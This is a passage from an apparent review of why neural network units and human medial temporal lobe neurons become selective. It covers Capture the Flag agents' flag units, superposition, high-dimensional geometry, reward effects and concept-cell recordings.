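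A researcher could control for both effects by feeding the same recorded games to every checkpoint, which would keep the scenes and base rates identical. Lovering and colleagues' constructed boards serve the same purpose in Hex. The recordings would have to include the network's other inputs, the previous actions and rewards. Fixing the rewards also helps because the agent's reward table changed during training. If the reward for a teammate's pickup rose from 0.5 to 5, the signal marking that event would become ten times as strong.

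However, another agent's games may put a network into states that it would never reach in its own games. The researcher should therefore also test each checkpoint on its own games, choosing steps so that the teammate is in view equally often with and without the flag. If, in both tests, the hit rate rises and the false-alarm rate doesn't, a change in behaviour is unlikely to explain the improvement.

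Copying between agents could produce another kind of false history. Suppose that at 45,000 games agent 7 has a code distributed across many units, while agent 12 already has a flag unit. If agent 7 then loses a comparison and receives a copy of agent 12's network, its later checkpoints will appear to show many units giving way to one, even though its original network never developed a flag unit. The copied flag unit need not help agents win, since it may have arisen in a network that was good at tagging.

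A log of every copy would solve this problem. The researcher could use it to trace the finished agent's network back through each copy to its original ancestor, and then analyse only the checkpoints on that line.

Choosing the best unit again at each checkpoint can also mislead. For example, three units might have accuracies of 80, 66 and 73 percent at one checkpoint, 72, 85 and 68 percent at the next, and 70, 71 and 90 percent at a third. The best score rises from 80 to 85 to 90 percent, but a different unit achieves it each time and none improves at both steps. The researcher should instead choose a unit at 200,000 games using half of the recordings, then measure that unit at earlier and later checkpoints using the other half. Tracking the unit chosen from the finished agent in the same way would show whether it is the one that appeared at 200,000 games.

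Repeating the training from different random starting weights would also show whether the unit typically appears at 200,000 games. Some of these runs could train single agents with copying switched off.

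## Why single units become selective: theory and simulation

A fact can be as easy to decode from many units together as from one alone, so the Capture the Flag agent's good play doesn't explain why it developed a teammate-flag unit. The candidate explanations concern how units compute, the demands of short-term memory, how many facts a network must store, and the geometry of large sets of inputs. The agent's reward may also have helped by marking when a flag changed hands.

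### Units as convenient places for a yes-or-no fact

In a purely linear layer, single units have no special status. Suppose the hidden activations h are weighted sums of the inputs x, and the outputs y are weighted sums of the hidden activations:

h = Wx and y = Vh

W and V are tables of weights. Replacing W with RW applies any rotation R to the hidden activations, and replacing V with VRᵀ undoes it in the next layer. The outputs are unchanged because VRᵀRWx = VWx. If one unit carried the fact about the flag before a rotation of 45 degrees, two units share it afterwards, and the network performs equally well. Since the outputs are identical, they can't make training favor either version.

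A non-linear function that acts on each unit separately removes this freedom. For example, take activations of 1 and −1 and a function that sets negative values to zero. Applying the function and then rotating by 45 degrees gives 0.71 and 0.71, but rotating first and then applying the function gives 1.41 and 0. Because the results differ, the next layer can't undo a rotation applied before the function, and the directions of the single units differ from all others.

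The gates of an LSTM give single units a further advantage. Each unit updates its internal memory c by its own rule:

new c = (keep gate × old c) + (input gate × new content)

Suppose the network has to remember whether the teammate has the flag (a) while it keeps updating whether an opponent is in view (b). If one unit stores a and another stores b, the first can keep its value while the second updates. But if the units store a + b and a − b, neither can keep a and discard b through its gates alone. The network would have to recover a from their sum at every step and write it back together with the new b.

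The output function also suits yes-or-no facts because it flattens out at high and low values, so a unit with a strongly positive or negative internal memory gives a steady signal. If the memory is 2 and noise moves it up or down by 0.5, the output stays between 0.91 and 0.99. Around a memory of 0, the same noise moves the output between −0.46 and 0.46.

These features make it convenient, but not necessary, for a network to use a single unit. Wijmans and colleagues' blind agents also had LSTMs, yet the evidence that they detected collisions came from ten units taken together. The baseline agent in Capture the Flag had an LSTM too, so gates alone can't explain why it had fewer selective units than the population agent. Mixed units also don't prove that a network lacks room for its features, because, as *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* points out, a network can store features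 in fully separate directions that don't line up with its units.

A researcher could test alignment on the existing recordings by applying many random rotations to the hidden states and searching the new axes for selectivity. If the real units separated the flag situations much better than any rotated axis, the architecture or training must have favoured single units.

### Holding several items at once

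Patterns of activity can become ambiguous when a network holds two items at once. Suppose Rachel activates units 1 and 2, Monica units 3 and 4, Joey units 1 and 3, and Ross units 2 and 4. Rachel and Monica together activate all four units, but so do Joey and Ross. Researchers call this ambiguity the superposition catastrophe. According to the University of Bristol, where the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers works, it disappears if one unit codes for Rachel, another for Monica and another for Joey.

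Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014), in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations*, argued that this ambiguity is one reason the cortex has selective neurons. They trained a recurrent network to hold several words at once over the same units, and it developed units selective for single letters and single words. It developed more of these units when it had to hold more items at once.

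Their follow-up, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information* (2015), tested when this happens. A network received up to nine words one after another and then had to repeat them in order. Each word had three parts with ten options each, giving 1,000 possible words. The network had 30 input units (one for each option), 200 hidden units, and 30 output units. The researchers varied the number of words used in training and whether the network saw lists or single words.

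They scored a hidden unit by its lowest activation for any word containing a certain letter, minus its highest activation for any word without it. A positive score means the two sets of activations don't overlap, which is the strict local standard that Gale and colleagues applied to AlexNet. For example, one unit scored 0.73 for the letter K.

| Training | Words in the training vocabulary | Recall of words not used in training | Units scoring above 0.5 |
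|---|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | 30 | 81% | 0 |
| One word at a time | 300 | 100% | 0 |
| Lists | 30 | Very poor | 0 |
| Lists | 300 | Close to recall of trained words | 14 |

The researchers repeated the simulations five times, and selective units appeared only in the last condition, where an average of 12.4 units scored above 0.5. They suggest that with only 30 words, the network could resolve an ambiguous blend by guessing the most likely familiar words, which would explain why it failed on new words. With 300 words, too many combinations could produce the same blend for guessing to work.

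The condition with selective units also needed the most training, about 15 million trials. To test whether difficulty explained the selectivity, Bowers and colleagues made the single-word task harder by reducing the hidden units from 200 to as few as 10. The smallest network needed 10 million trials, but none of the reduced networks developed a unit scoring above 0.5, so difficulty is an unlikely explanation.

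On average, removing a selective unit made the network fail on about a quarter of the words containing its letter and almost none of the others. However, removing the most selective unit, which scored 0.99 for the letter I, had no effect. Removing another unit for I, which scored only 0.42, made the network fail on every word containing that letter. Redundancy can't explain all such cases, because removing the only unit for the letter X had no effect either.

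The simulations also show that having to hold several items isn't enough to produce selective units, since the network trained on lists from the small vocabulary had none. Botvinick and Plaut argued in 2006 that their recall network coped with blends through a bias towards likely sequences. Bowers and colleagues accept this explanation for small vocabularies and describe other models that avoid blends by storing items in the connection weights.

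Distributed patterns can also remain distinguishable when a network adds them together. Suppose each item is a random pattern of +1 and −1 across 10,000 units. Multiplying a pattern by itself, unit by unit, and adding the results gives 10,000, while two different patterns typically give a total within about 100 of zero. If five patterns are added together, comparing the sum with a single pattern in the same way gives a total close to 10,000 if that pattern was included and close to zero if it wasn't. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) calculates that the information a recurrent network can hold this way grows in proportion to its number of units, even if their outputs level off. Selective units are therefore not the only solution, although training won't necessarily find such distributed patterns.

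Conditions other than short-term memory can also produce selective units. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) reviews evidence of selective codes in networks without recurrent connections and investigates when simple networks learn them.

Another weakness of the list simulations is that each letter already had its own input and output unit. A hidden unit for K could therefore develop by linking one input to one output. When Bowers and colleagues repeated an earlier simulation that coded each letter as a pattern across five input units, they found no selective units. But that network also had a vocabulary of only 25 letters, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

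The Capture the Flag agent receives pixels, so it has no input unit that directly represents a teammate holding the flag. But it has to track several facts that can be true at once, such as a teammate carrying the enemy flag while an opponent carries the agent's own flag. Separate units for these facts would keep the network from confusing one combination with another. However, the baseline agent had to track the same facts, so this argument doesn't explain the difference between the two agents.

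### Storing more facts than there are units

Research on artificial networks also uses "superposition" in another sense, to mean storing more variables than there are units, as overlapping patterns. The problem in this sense is the number of variables a network has to represent over its lifetime, whether or not they are present at the same time.

*Toy Models of Superposition*, an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, studies a small network that compresses five features into two hidden dimensions and then reconstructs them. If the features are present most of the time, the network represents the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. If the features are usually absent, it can store more of them in overlapping directions, with some interference between them.

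A simple example shows why rarity matters. A network can store five features in two dimensions by giving each feature an arrow that points outwards from a shared centre, with the arrows 72 degrees apart. To read a feature, the network measures how far the hidden activity extends along its arrow, subtracts 0.31 and sets negative results to zero. If only one feature is present, with a value of 1, its own reading is 0.69 and the other four are zero, so there are no false readings.

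When two features that aren't neighbours are present together, their arrows partly cancel, so both readings fall to zero, while the absent feature between them gets a false reading of 0.31. If each feature is independently present in 1 percent of cases, two or more occur together in about one case in 1,000, but if each is present in half of cases, this happens 81 percent of the time. Interference therefore does much more harm when features are common, especially if errors about them matter a great deal.

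The theory predicts that a network will have mixed units when it has to represent more variables than it has units, and that it will represent common, important variables more cleanly. A teammate having the flag is probably common and important enough to get a cleaner representation. Both flags are probably seldom stray at the same time, so a network could represent this situation with a pattern that overlaps with others.

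Superposition alone doesn't predict a flag unit, however. The toy network's hidden layer is linear, so a clean direction can still be spread across several units. Predicting a single unit also requires that gates or non-linear functions favour the units' own directions.

Another difficulty is that anyone who finds a unit for a teammate's flag can conclude afterwards that the fact must have been important. A proper test would estimate importance separately, for example by measuring how much each fact improves predictions of future reward. It would then check whether common, important facts had the most selective units, measuring selectivity by the area under the ROC curve so that rare facts didn't gain an unfair advantage.

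### One neuron with many inputs

Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin (2018), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain*, offer a geometric explanation for concept cells. They treat each item as a vector with one dimension for each input to a neuron. In high dimensions, two random vectors are nearly always close to perpendicular. If the vectors have length 1, their dot product, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, typically differs from 0 by only 1/√n in n dimensions.

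Suppose a neuron's weights point exactly towards one item, and it fires when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds 0.5. A random other item has about a 6 percent chance of making it fire if there are 10 inputs, and less than a one in a million chance if there are 100. With many inputs, a weighted sum and a threshold are therefore enough to pick out one item from a very large set.

In a later review, *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World* (2020), the same researchers give a precise condition for this kind of separation. An item x is separable from a set Y if

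x · y ≤ α(x · x) for every y in Y

where the dot means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results, and α is less than 1. If 2.7 million points are drawn evenly and independently from a 100-dimensional ball, the probability that every point is separable from all the others is above 99 percent.

The main assumption is that the items aren't concentrated in a small part of the space. Images from a game are, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. The review acknowledges the mathematician Věra Kůrková's objection that real data are seldom independent samples from simple distributions. Some of its theorems relax these assumptions, but according to the review, there is still no general theory for dependent data.

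The method has worked on some real data. The review describes adding one unit to a pedestrian-detection network to correct 25 false detections. When the researchers reduced the network's 4,096 features to more than 87 combined features, this unit removed all 25 errors without causing new ones on the training images. With 50 or fewer combined features, the separation was imperfect.

Calvo Tapia, Tyukin and Makarov (2021), in *Universal principles justify the existence of concept cells*, add a learning process in which a neuron that fires for an item shifts its weights towards that item. This is a form of Hebbian learning, which strengthens a connection when its input and the neuron are active together. Before learning, at most 37 percent of neurons can respond to exactly one item, however many inputs they have. After learning, the share depends sharply on the number of inputs. For 400 items,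 their formula gives a share near zero with 10 inputs and above 99 percent with 30.

These neurons respond to individual items, not concepts. A second layer learns to link several items that occur close together in time. In one simulation, the first layer responded to 48 sound waves and the second to the 12 musical notes they represented, regardless of the waves' timing. Doubling the number of linked items requires about eight times as many inputs. Calvo Tapia and colleagues suggest that overloaded neurons could also respond to the wrong items, and they compare this with the Aniston neuron's response to Lisa Kudrow.

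This shows that one neuron can be enough, but it explains less about the flag units. "My teammate has the flag" covers millions of different situations, and a useful unit has to respond alike to all of them rather than pick out one. Random vectors at right angles give no reason for those situations to have anything in common. The agent also learns through backpropagation and reward instead of Hebbian learning within each neuron.

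Still, the argument helps explain how information spread across many units could later appear in one. A unit calculates a weighted sum of its inputs, as a linear probe does. If a probe can read the flag fact from a unit's inputs, training could in principle give the unit the same weights. This would make the late appearance of a flag unit possible but doesn't explain why training would produce one.

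### The agent's latent variable

The design of the Capture the Flag agent could also encourage a network to separate facts. At each step, the agent draws a list of random numbers called its latent variable. The fast network's distribution for this variable and the slow network's forecast both treat its components as independent, so the penalty for a difference between them is a sum with one term for each component. This gives each component a special status, much as gates do for units.

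However, Jaderberg and colleagues found the flag units in the hidden state that comes before the latent variable. A linear function converts the hidden state into the mean and the logarithm of the spread for each component of the latent variable. It can combine many hidden units into one component, so a clean component doesn't require a clean hidden unit. A hidden unit could still become clean indirectly, by copying a clean component from the previous latent variable, which is also an input to the fast network.

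A researcher could look for this by fitting decision stumps to the means of the latent components as well as to the hidden units. If the latent components were more selective for flag facts than the hidden units, and became selective earlier, the penalty would be a plausible cause.

In the original experiments, Jaderberg and colleagues trained two intermediate versions of the agent that could help separate this explanation from others. However, they report numbers of selective units only for the baseline and the full agent.

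| Agent | Trained in a population | Rewards change during training | Two speeds and latent variable | Highly selective units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play baseline with fixed rewards | No | No | No | 2 |
| Population with fixed rewards | Yes | No | No | Not reported |
| Population with its own rewards | Yes | Yes | No | Not reported |
| Full agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |

If the third agent had four such units, then these units could form without the latent variable. If the number rose only between the second and third agents, the difference in rewards would be the likely cause. Each version would need several training runs, because a difference of two units could easily arise by chance.

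### Reward as a marker of flag events

The reward explanation is inferred from the agent's equations and reward tables, and nobody has published a test of it. The previous step's reward is one of the network's inputs, so a rewarded event also changes this input. Every agent in the population started with a non-zero reward for each event, including pickups by its teammate and by opponents, which carried no reward in the baseline.

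| Change in the game | Initial reward in the population | Baseline's fixed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Teammate picks up the enemy flag | Positive | 0 |
| Teammate captures the enemy flag | Positive | 5 |
| Teammate drops the flag after an opponent's tag | No event | No event |
| Opponent picks up the agent's flag | Negative | 0 |
| Opponent captures the agent's flag | Negative | 0 |
| Agent tags the opponent carrying its flag | Positive | 2 |
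| Teammate tags the opponent carrying its flag | No event | No event |

The size of the reward may even have identified the event. The program drew each initial reward size independently from a range of 0.1 to 10. For example, one agent might have received 0.8 when its teammate picked up a flag and 2.3 when it picked one up itself. A unit that learned to turn on at 0.8 and hold its value would correctly mark the start of each carry by the teammate. The baseline received 1 point for three different events (picking up a flag, returning one, and tagging an opponent who wasn't carrying one), so a reward of 1 was less informative.

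The entries changed over training, but they couldn't reach zero through the process that Jaderberg and colleagues describe, because each change raised or lowered an inherited value by 20 percent. Reducing an entry from 1 to below 0.1 would take at least 11 consecutive reductions. The reward signal could still become too weak for the network to use. Their text doesn't give the final entry for a teammate's pickup.

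Reward could also have influenced the units through learning. One of the agent's side tasks was to predict reward from three consecutive observations, and half of the examples led to a non-zero reward. A teammate's pickup was in this half in the population, so detecting signs of it in the images would help the network make this prediction. In the baseline, the pickup was in the zero-reward half unless something else produced a reward at the same time.

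This explanation is more specific than the others about why the two agents might differ, but it is incomplete because reward doesn't mark every loss of a flag. The baseline agent also developed two selective units under the fixed reward scheme, although Jaderberg and colleagues don't say in their text which facts those units tracked.

A simple test would be to block the reward input in a trained agent while leaving the images unchanged. If the teammate-flag unit then failed to turn on at pickups, it would depend on the reward signal. If it still turned on, the signal might have helped it develop during training. Researchers could test this by training new population agents, some with the entry for a teammate's pickup fixed at zero and others with the usual entry but no reward input. The first change removes both effects of reward for that event, and the second removes only the input.

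### What reinforcement learning itself contributes

The Bowers simulations used supervised learning, so selective units can form without reward. Reward may still affect which facts a network represents and how it groups them. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compared two algorithms, DQN and PPO, on a maze with six binary choices on the way to a goal. DQN learns to estimate the future reward from each action, while PPO adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. The two networks had the same layers apart from their outputs, and both solved the maze.

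DQN learned similar activity patterns for places with equivalent positions in the maze, such as mirror-image junctions at the same distance from the goal. PPO learned similar patterns for places where the best action was the same. Only 5 percent of the pairs of places that shared a best action also had equivalent positions in the maze.

DQN and PPO also differ in how they collect experience, so the researchers trained a third agent with SARSA, which estimates future reward, like DQN, but learns from its own current behaviour, like PPO. The SARSA agent's activity patterns resembled DQN's, so the learning objective is a more likely cause than the method of collecting data. The difference between DQN and PPO also appeared in Pong and in a pole-balancing task, but the evidence for DQN's grouping was weaker there, especially in Pong.

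The Capture the Flag agent combines both objectives, since it adjusts action probabilities directly and also estimates future reward. If adjusting action probabilities dominated, as it did in PPO, the agent might group situations mainly by the action they require. But the agent doesn't always need to take the same action when a teammate has the flag, because the best movement depends on the map and the agent's position. The flag unit therefore can't simply be an action unit, though it may affect longer strategies such as defending the base.

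Halvagal and colleagues' results don't show whether either objective favours single units, because they compared whole layers using a similarity measure that doesn't change when all the activity patterns are rotated together. A network with one unit for a fact would get the same result as a rotated version of it with no such unit. They also studied networks without recurrent memory, in a task where the current image was enough to identify the agent's place in the maze.

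*Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues, 2025) compares recurrent networks trained with reinforcement learning (PPO) to networks trained with supervised learning. The networks were trained to judge whichever of two noisy signals a cue indicated and to ignore the other. After reinforcement learning, activity often kept cycling while a signal was present, especially when the evidence was weak, whereas after supervised learning it nearly always settled into a fixed pattern.

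The networks also contained groups of units that responded selectively to evidence for one answer or the other. These groups were about equal in size after reinforcement learning but usually unequal after supervised learning, although the networks reached similar accuracy. This difference is no reason to expect each fact to have its own unit. The amount of cycling also depended strongly on the range of the starting weights, so a comparison using only one range could have exaggerated or hidden the difference in cycling between the two learning methods.

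The number of uses a network has for a fact may affect how it represents that fact more than the form of feedback does. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2023) found that learning many tasks produced abstract representations, which allow a rule learned in one context to work in another, under both supervised and reinforcement learning. In Capture the Flag, the agent has several uses for its teammate's flag status, including choosing where to go and predicting reward. But an abstract representation can still be a direction in the activity of many units rather than a single selective unit.

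A researcher could separate the effect of reward from the effect of playing the game by training a new network to copy the finished agent's actions. The new network would have the same recurrent layers and receive the same images, but no reward or reward-based side tasks. If it also developed a teammate-flag unit, learning to choose the right actions would be enough to produce one without reinforcement learning. If it played equally well without such a unit, the reward signal, the side tasks or the original course of training would become more likely explanations.

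## Recordings from patients: what concept cells respond to

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network, but in the human brain they can record only a few dozen neurons at a time, in patients who need electrodes for medical reasons. The evidence about concept cells therefore depends on which neurons happen to be near an electrode and which pictures a patient sees in about half an hour.

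### Electrodes, spike sorting and screening

Drugs fail to control the seizures of about a quarter of people with epilepsy. Surgeons can help some of these patients by removing the tissue where the seizures begin. When scans and scalp recordings don't show clearly where that is, surgeons implant thin probes deep in the brain and monitor the patient for days or weeks until enough seizures have occurred. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers use this time to record individual neurons. A bundle of wires, each 40 micrometres wide, runs through the hollow probe and sticks out 3 to 5 millimetres beyond its tip, where it can pick up the neurons' spikes.

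Doctors choose the sites purely for diagnosis, covering several suspected areas. Usually only a few of these areas turn out to be involved in the seizures, so many of the recorded neurons are probably in fairly healthy tissue. For ethical reasons, researchers can't check this by making the same recordings in healthy volunteers.

One wire often picks up several neurons. Spike sorting separates them by the shape of their spikes, which differs from neuron to neuron. In one 16-minute recording from the hippocampus, Rey and colleagues detected 17,439 spikes and sorted them into five groups. A group with 4 percent of the spikes responded to a picture of Vladimir Putin, and another with 1 percent responded to the Taj Mahal. The Taj Mahal response could not be seen before sorting because more active neurons masked it. Even after sorting, some groups still mix the spikes of several neurons, so a group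 that responds to two people might contain two neurons that each respond to one.

Most neurons in this region do not respond to most pictures, so researchers first have to find pictures that draw a response. In a screening session, the patient sees about 100 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and often relatives, each shown six times for one second. The researchers analyse the recordings and return within hours for a test session, before the wires shift and no longer record from the same neurons. In the test session, the patient sees several different views of each item that drew a response.

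### The 2005 recordings

In earlier recordings, one neuron had responded only to three completely different pictures of Bill Clinton. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues studied such cases systematically in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), recording from eight patients in 21 test sessions. Sessions included an average of 88.6 pictures, with three to eight views of each of about 14 people or things. To keep the patients attentive, the researchers had them press a key to report whether each picture contained a face.

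For each picture, the researchers took the median number of spikes over its six showings, counting from 300 to 1,000 milliseconds after it appeared. They counted this as a response if the median was at least two spikes and also more than five standard deviations above the neuron's average before pictures appeared. The Aniston neuron, for example, was almost silent between pictures. Five standard deviations above its average came to only 0.82 spikes, so for a neuron this quiet, the two-spike minimum is the stricter condition.

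Of the 993 signals recorded, 343 came from single neurons and 650 were mixed. Across both types, 132 signals responded to at least one picture, and these responded on average to only 2.8 percent of the pictures. To test for invariance, the researchers calculated, for each responsive signal, the area under the ROC curve for separating pictures of one person or thing from all the others. The Aniston neuron had an area of 1, because each of the seven pictures of her by herself drew a stronger response than any of the 80 other pictures. The researchers repeated the calculation for 99 random sets with the same number of pictures. A signal counted as invariant only if the real set had a larger area than all 99 random sets.

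This test slightly favors the real set. The researchers tested a person only if at least one picture of that person had drawn a response, and they included that picture in the calculation. With five pictures, including one already known to draw a response raises the expected area from 0.5 to about 0.6, even if the other four have no special effect. The signals that passed had areas from 0.76 to 1, with a median of 0.94, so this bias can't explain most of them.

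Of the 132 responsive signals, 51 were invariant: 38 to a person, six to a landmark, five to an animal and two to a food. One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, her written name, and pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not to other images of Catwoman. A mixed signal responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, and the patient believed both buildings were the Opera House.

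Eight of the 51 signals responded to two people, or to a person and an object. Six of the eight mixed the activity of more than one neuron, so some of them may have combined neurons with one preferred item each. But the other two came from single neurons. The patients had seen only about 14 people or things in several views, so if a neuron had a second preferred item, it would usually not have been among them.

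### Written and spoken names

A written name looks nothing like a face, so it is a stronger test of invariance than another photograph. Quian Quiroga and colleagues also showed names in 18 of the 21 sessions. Eight of the 132 responsive signals responded to pictures of a person or thing and to the matching name, but to no other name.

Quian Quiroga's group added names spoken by a computer in *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009). Some neurons responded to the same person in pictures, text and sound. Such responses became more common further along the pathway through the medial temporal lobe to the hippocampus. The paper also reports that these responses could form within a day or two. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes two of its examples. One neuron, in the hippocampus, responded to three pictures of Oprah Winfrey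 and to her written and spoken names, and more weakly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. Another, in the entorhinal cortex, responded to Saddam Hussein in all three forms and to nothing else in the set.

In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) showed each picture 30 times, because six showings are too few to compare a neuron's responses to different pictures of the same person. Six patients saw three pictures of each person, read the person's name and heard it spoken. Of 450 recorded signals, 35 responded to at least one person, which gave 47 pairs of a signal and a person it responded to. The response was invariant across pictures in 77 percent of these pairs. The written name drew a response in 38 percent and the spoken name in 45 percent, and 28 percent met all three criteria.

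These shares are much higher than the eight out of 132 in 2005, partly because the 2005 figure is a share of all signals that responded to any picture, including those that weren't invariant. The extra showings would also make weak responses to names easier to detect. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports an intermediate share. Of 314 neurons that responded to exactly one picture, 86 also responded to its written name. The study uses the term "concept cell" only for those 86. By this stricter definition, most of the selective neurons in such recordings are not known to be concept cells.

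### A delay of about 300 milliseconds

Concept cells respond surprisingly late. In monkeys, neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, the last mainly visual stage before the medial temporal lobe, respond about 100 milliseconds after a picture appears. Human neurons at the corresponding stage have a similar delay. Although this stage connects directly to the medial temporal lobe, neurons in the medial temporal lobe respond about 300 milliseconds after the picture appears, on average.

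*Latency and Selectivity of Single Neurons Indicate Hierarchical Processing* (2008), based on 96 sessions with 35 patients, found that neurons that responded later tended to be more selective. Neurons in the parahippocampal cortex, which are less selective, respond 50 to 100 milliseconds before the others, according to *Perceptual and contextual awareness*. Rey and colleagues suggest in their 2014 review that further processing during this gap combines information from different senses into one concept, perhaps with help from other areas such as the prefrontal cortex. The 2020 recordings fit this suggestion, since neurons responded later to written and spoken names than to pictures.

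People probably do not need these neurons to recognise a picture, since patients who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of the brain can generally still perceive images normally. The neurons seem instead to receive the result of recognition. When researchers showed a picture so briefly that a patient recognised it only some of the time, the neurons responded only when the patient recognised it, although the picture and its duration were the same each time.

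Kubska and Kamiński describe another experiment, in which patients saw blends of two familiar faces. A neuron whose preferred face was Whoopi Goldberg's responded strongly to an ambiguous blend of her and Bob Marley when the patient recognised Goldberg, but not when the patient recognised Marley. However, later work by Reber and colleagues, also described by Kubska and Kamiński, found some response to a preferred picture even when the patient didn't consciously perceive it.

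### How many items each neuron responds to

Each neuron in the 2005 recordings probably responds to more than one item, although the recordings seem to suggest a single preferred one. Suppose a patient knows 20,000 people, places and things, and each neuron responds to exactly one of them. If the patient sees pictures of 88 different items, the chance that they include a given neuron's item is 88 in 20,000, or 0.44 percent. With 42 neurons recorded per session, a responsive neuron should then turn up in only about one of every five or six sessions.

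In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues analysed 1,425 signals from 34 sessions with 11 patients. Sessions averaged 42 signals and 88 pictures. On average, 7.9 signals responded in each session, about 43 times as many as expected if each neuron responded to only one item.

To find out how many items would be more plausible, let a be a neuron's sparseness, the share of all known items to which it responds. A neuron with a single item among 20,000 has a sparseness of 0.005 percent. The chance that a neuron ignores all 88 pictures is (1 − a)⁸⁸. Since about 81 percent of the signals did ignore them,

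(1 − a)⁸⁸ = 0.81, which gives a ≈ 0.24%

If a person knows 20,000 items, each neuron would respond to about 48 of them, or about 0.24 percent. Each item would activate the same share of neurons, which is 2.4 million if the medial temporal lobe has a billion.

Waydo and colleagues used a more careful version of this argument, which gives a range of plausible values instead of one. They began by treating every sparseness from 0 to 1 as equally likely and used Bayes' rule to update this with the recordings. For one neuron that responds to s out of S pictures, the result is

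plausibility of a ∝ aˢ(1 − a)ˢ̄, where s̄ = S − s

If a neuron responds to one of 100 pictures, the most plausible value for the share of all items it responds to is 1 percent. If it responds to none, the most plausible value is zero, but the average over all plausible values is still about 1 percent, because 100 pictures are too few to rule out that it responds to a few items it wasn't shown. Forty neurons that respond to no pictures are much stronger evidence of a sparse code than one such neuron. The researchers therefore used the number of neurons that responded and the number of pictures that drew a response to calculate one probability curve for each session, then averaged the 34 curves.

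The averaged curve peaks at 0.23 percent, close to the simple estimate, and has a mean of 0.54 percent. Lowering the threshold for a response from five standard deviations to three raises the mean to 1.2 percent. Using 0.54 percent and an estimate that adults recognise 10,000 to 30,000 objects, Waydo and colleagues concluded that each neuron responds to 50 to 150 items and that a typical item activates about five million neurons. (The 2014 review by Rey and colleagues cites this work for a figure below one million, but the original gives two to five million.)

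Several biases affect the estimate. Some of the unresponsive neurons may have nothing to do with recognising items, and leaving out half of them raises the mean to 0.9 percent. The other biases are probably larger and make the estimate too high. In one part of the hippocampus, a cluster of four wires has as many as 120 to 140 neurons within range, but researchers typically identify only one to five per electrode, because the rest hardly fire during the session. The pictures also tend to show items that matter to the patient. Neurons respond most often to photographs of relatives and of researchers the patient has met in hospital, followed by celebrities and then strangers. Waydo and colleagues therefore treat their figures as upper limits.

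### A large majority of nearly silent neurons

This calculation assumes that all neurons have the same sparseness, but the figures Waydo and colleagues give cast doubt on that. At a sparseness of 0.54 percent, their model predicts that 15.9 neurons per session should respond to a total of 17.9 pictures. In the recordings, almost as many pictures evoked a response, 16.4, but only 7.9 neurons responded. Each responsive neuron must therefore have responded to about two pictures or more on average, whereas the model predicts 1.3. The responses were concentrated in fewer neurons than they would have been if all neurons were equally sparse.

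Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, tested the assumption using published counts of how many neurons responded to no pictures, one picture, two pictures and so on, out of about 100 pictures. A model with the same sparseness for all neurons fitted these counts very badly. Adding a group of silent neurons improved the fit, but it was still poor. A model with two active groups fitted the hippocampal counts well. In that model, 7 percent of the neurons responded to 2.6 percent of items, and the other 93 percent responded to only 0.1 percent.

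The table applies these figures to 1,000 neurons from the hippocampus of a patient who sees 100 pictures and knows 20,000 items.

| | Less selective group | Nearly silent group |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the group | 70 | 930 |
| Neurons that respond to at least one picture | 65 | 89 |
| Neurons that respond to two or more pictures | 52 | 4 |
| Known items to which each neuron responds | 520 | 20 |

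The less selective group makes up 7 percent of the neurons but 42 percent of those that respond to anything. A researcher who studies only responsive neurons will therefore misjudge the typical neuron, which would respond to nothing in most sessions. Almost every neuron that responds to several pictures belongs to the less selective group, so we can learn little about the majority from examples such as the neuron that responds to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda.

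Neurons in the second group are extremely selective, but each would still respond to about 20 items. This estimate is less certain outside the hippocampus, where the two-group model fitted less well, particularly in the parahippocampal cortex. Magyar and Collins also found that correcting for signals that mix several neurons made the difference between the groups greater.

Some of the less selective cells may be interneurons, which mostly inhibit their neighbours, rather than pyramidal cells, which send signals to other regions. Researchers can roughly distinguish the two types by the width of their spikes and how often they fire. *Selectivity of pyramidal cells and interneurons in the human medial temporal lobe* (2011) reports that probable pyramidal cells are more selective than probable interneurons, and that probable pyramidal cells in the hippocampus are the most selective. An interneuron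 that responds to many items could suppress weakly active pyramidal cells, so that only the ones with the strongest input fire.

### Concepts, single items or visual features

Quian Quiroga and colleagues interpret their recordings as evidence of a sparse code for concepts, in which a group of neurons, called an assembly, responds to each concept and each neuron can belong to several assemblies. On this view, Lisa Kudrow activates the Aniston neuron because people associate the two actresses and their assemblies overlap. The 2014 review lists similar pairs, including the Eiffel Tower and the Tower of Pisa. Another neuron responded to both Prince William and Kate Middleton four weeks before their wedding, when the event was widely covered in the news.

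Jeffrey Bowers, whose simulated networks developed selective units for letters, favours a more local reading, in which a neuron can stand for one thing. *An extension of the localist representation theory* similarly argues that the brain uses grandmother cells widely. The response to Kudrow doesn't disprove a local code, because the neuron might stand for the series *Friends*. However, that wouldn't explain why the neuron didn't respond to pictures of Aniston with Brad Pitt, and it predicts responses to the rest of the cast. Unless researchers test predictions like this, they can defend a local reading whenever a neuron responds to two things, by finding something the two have in common.

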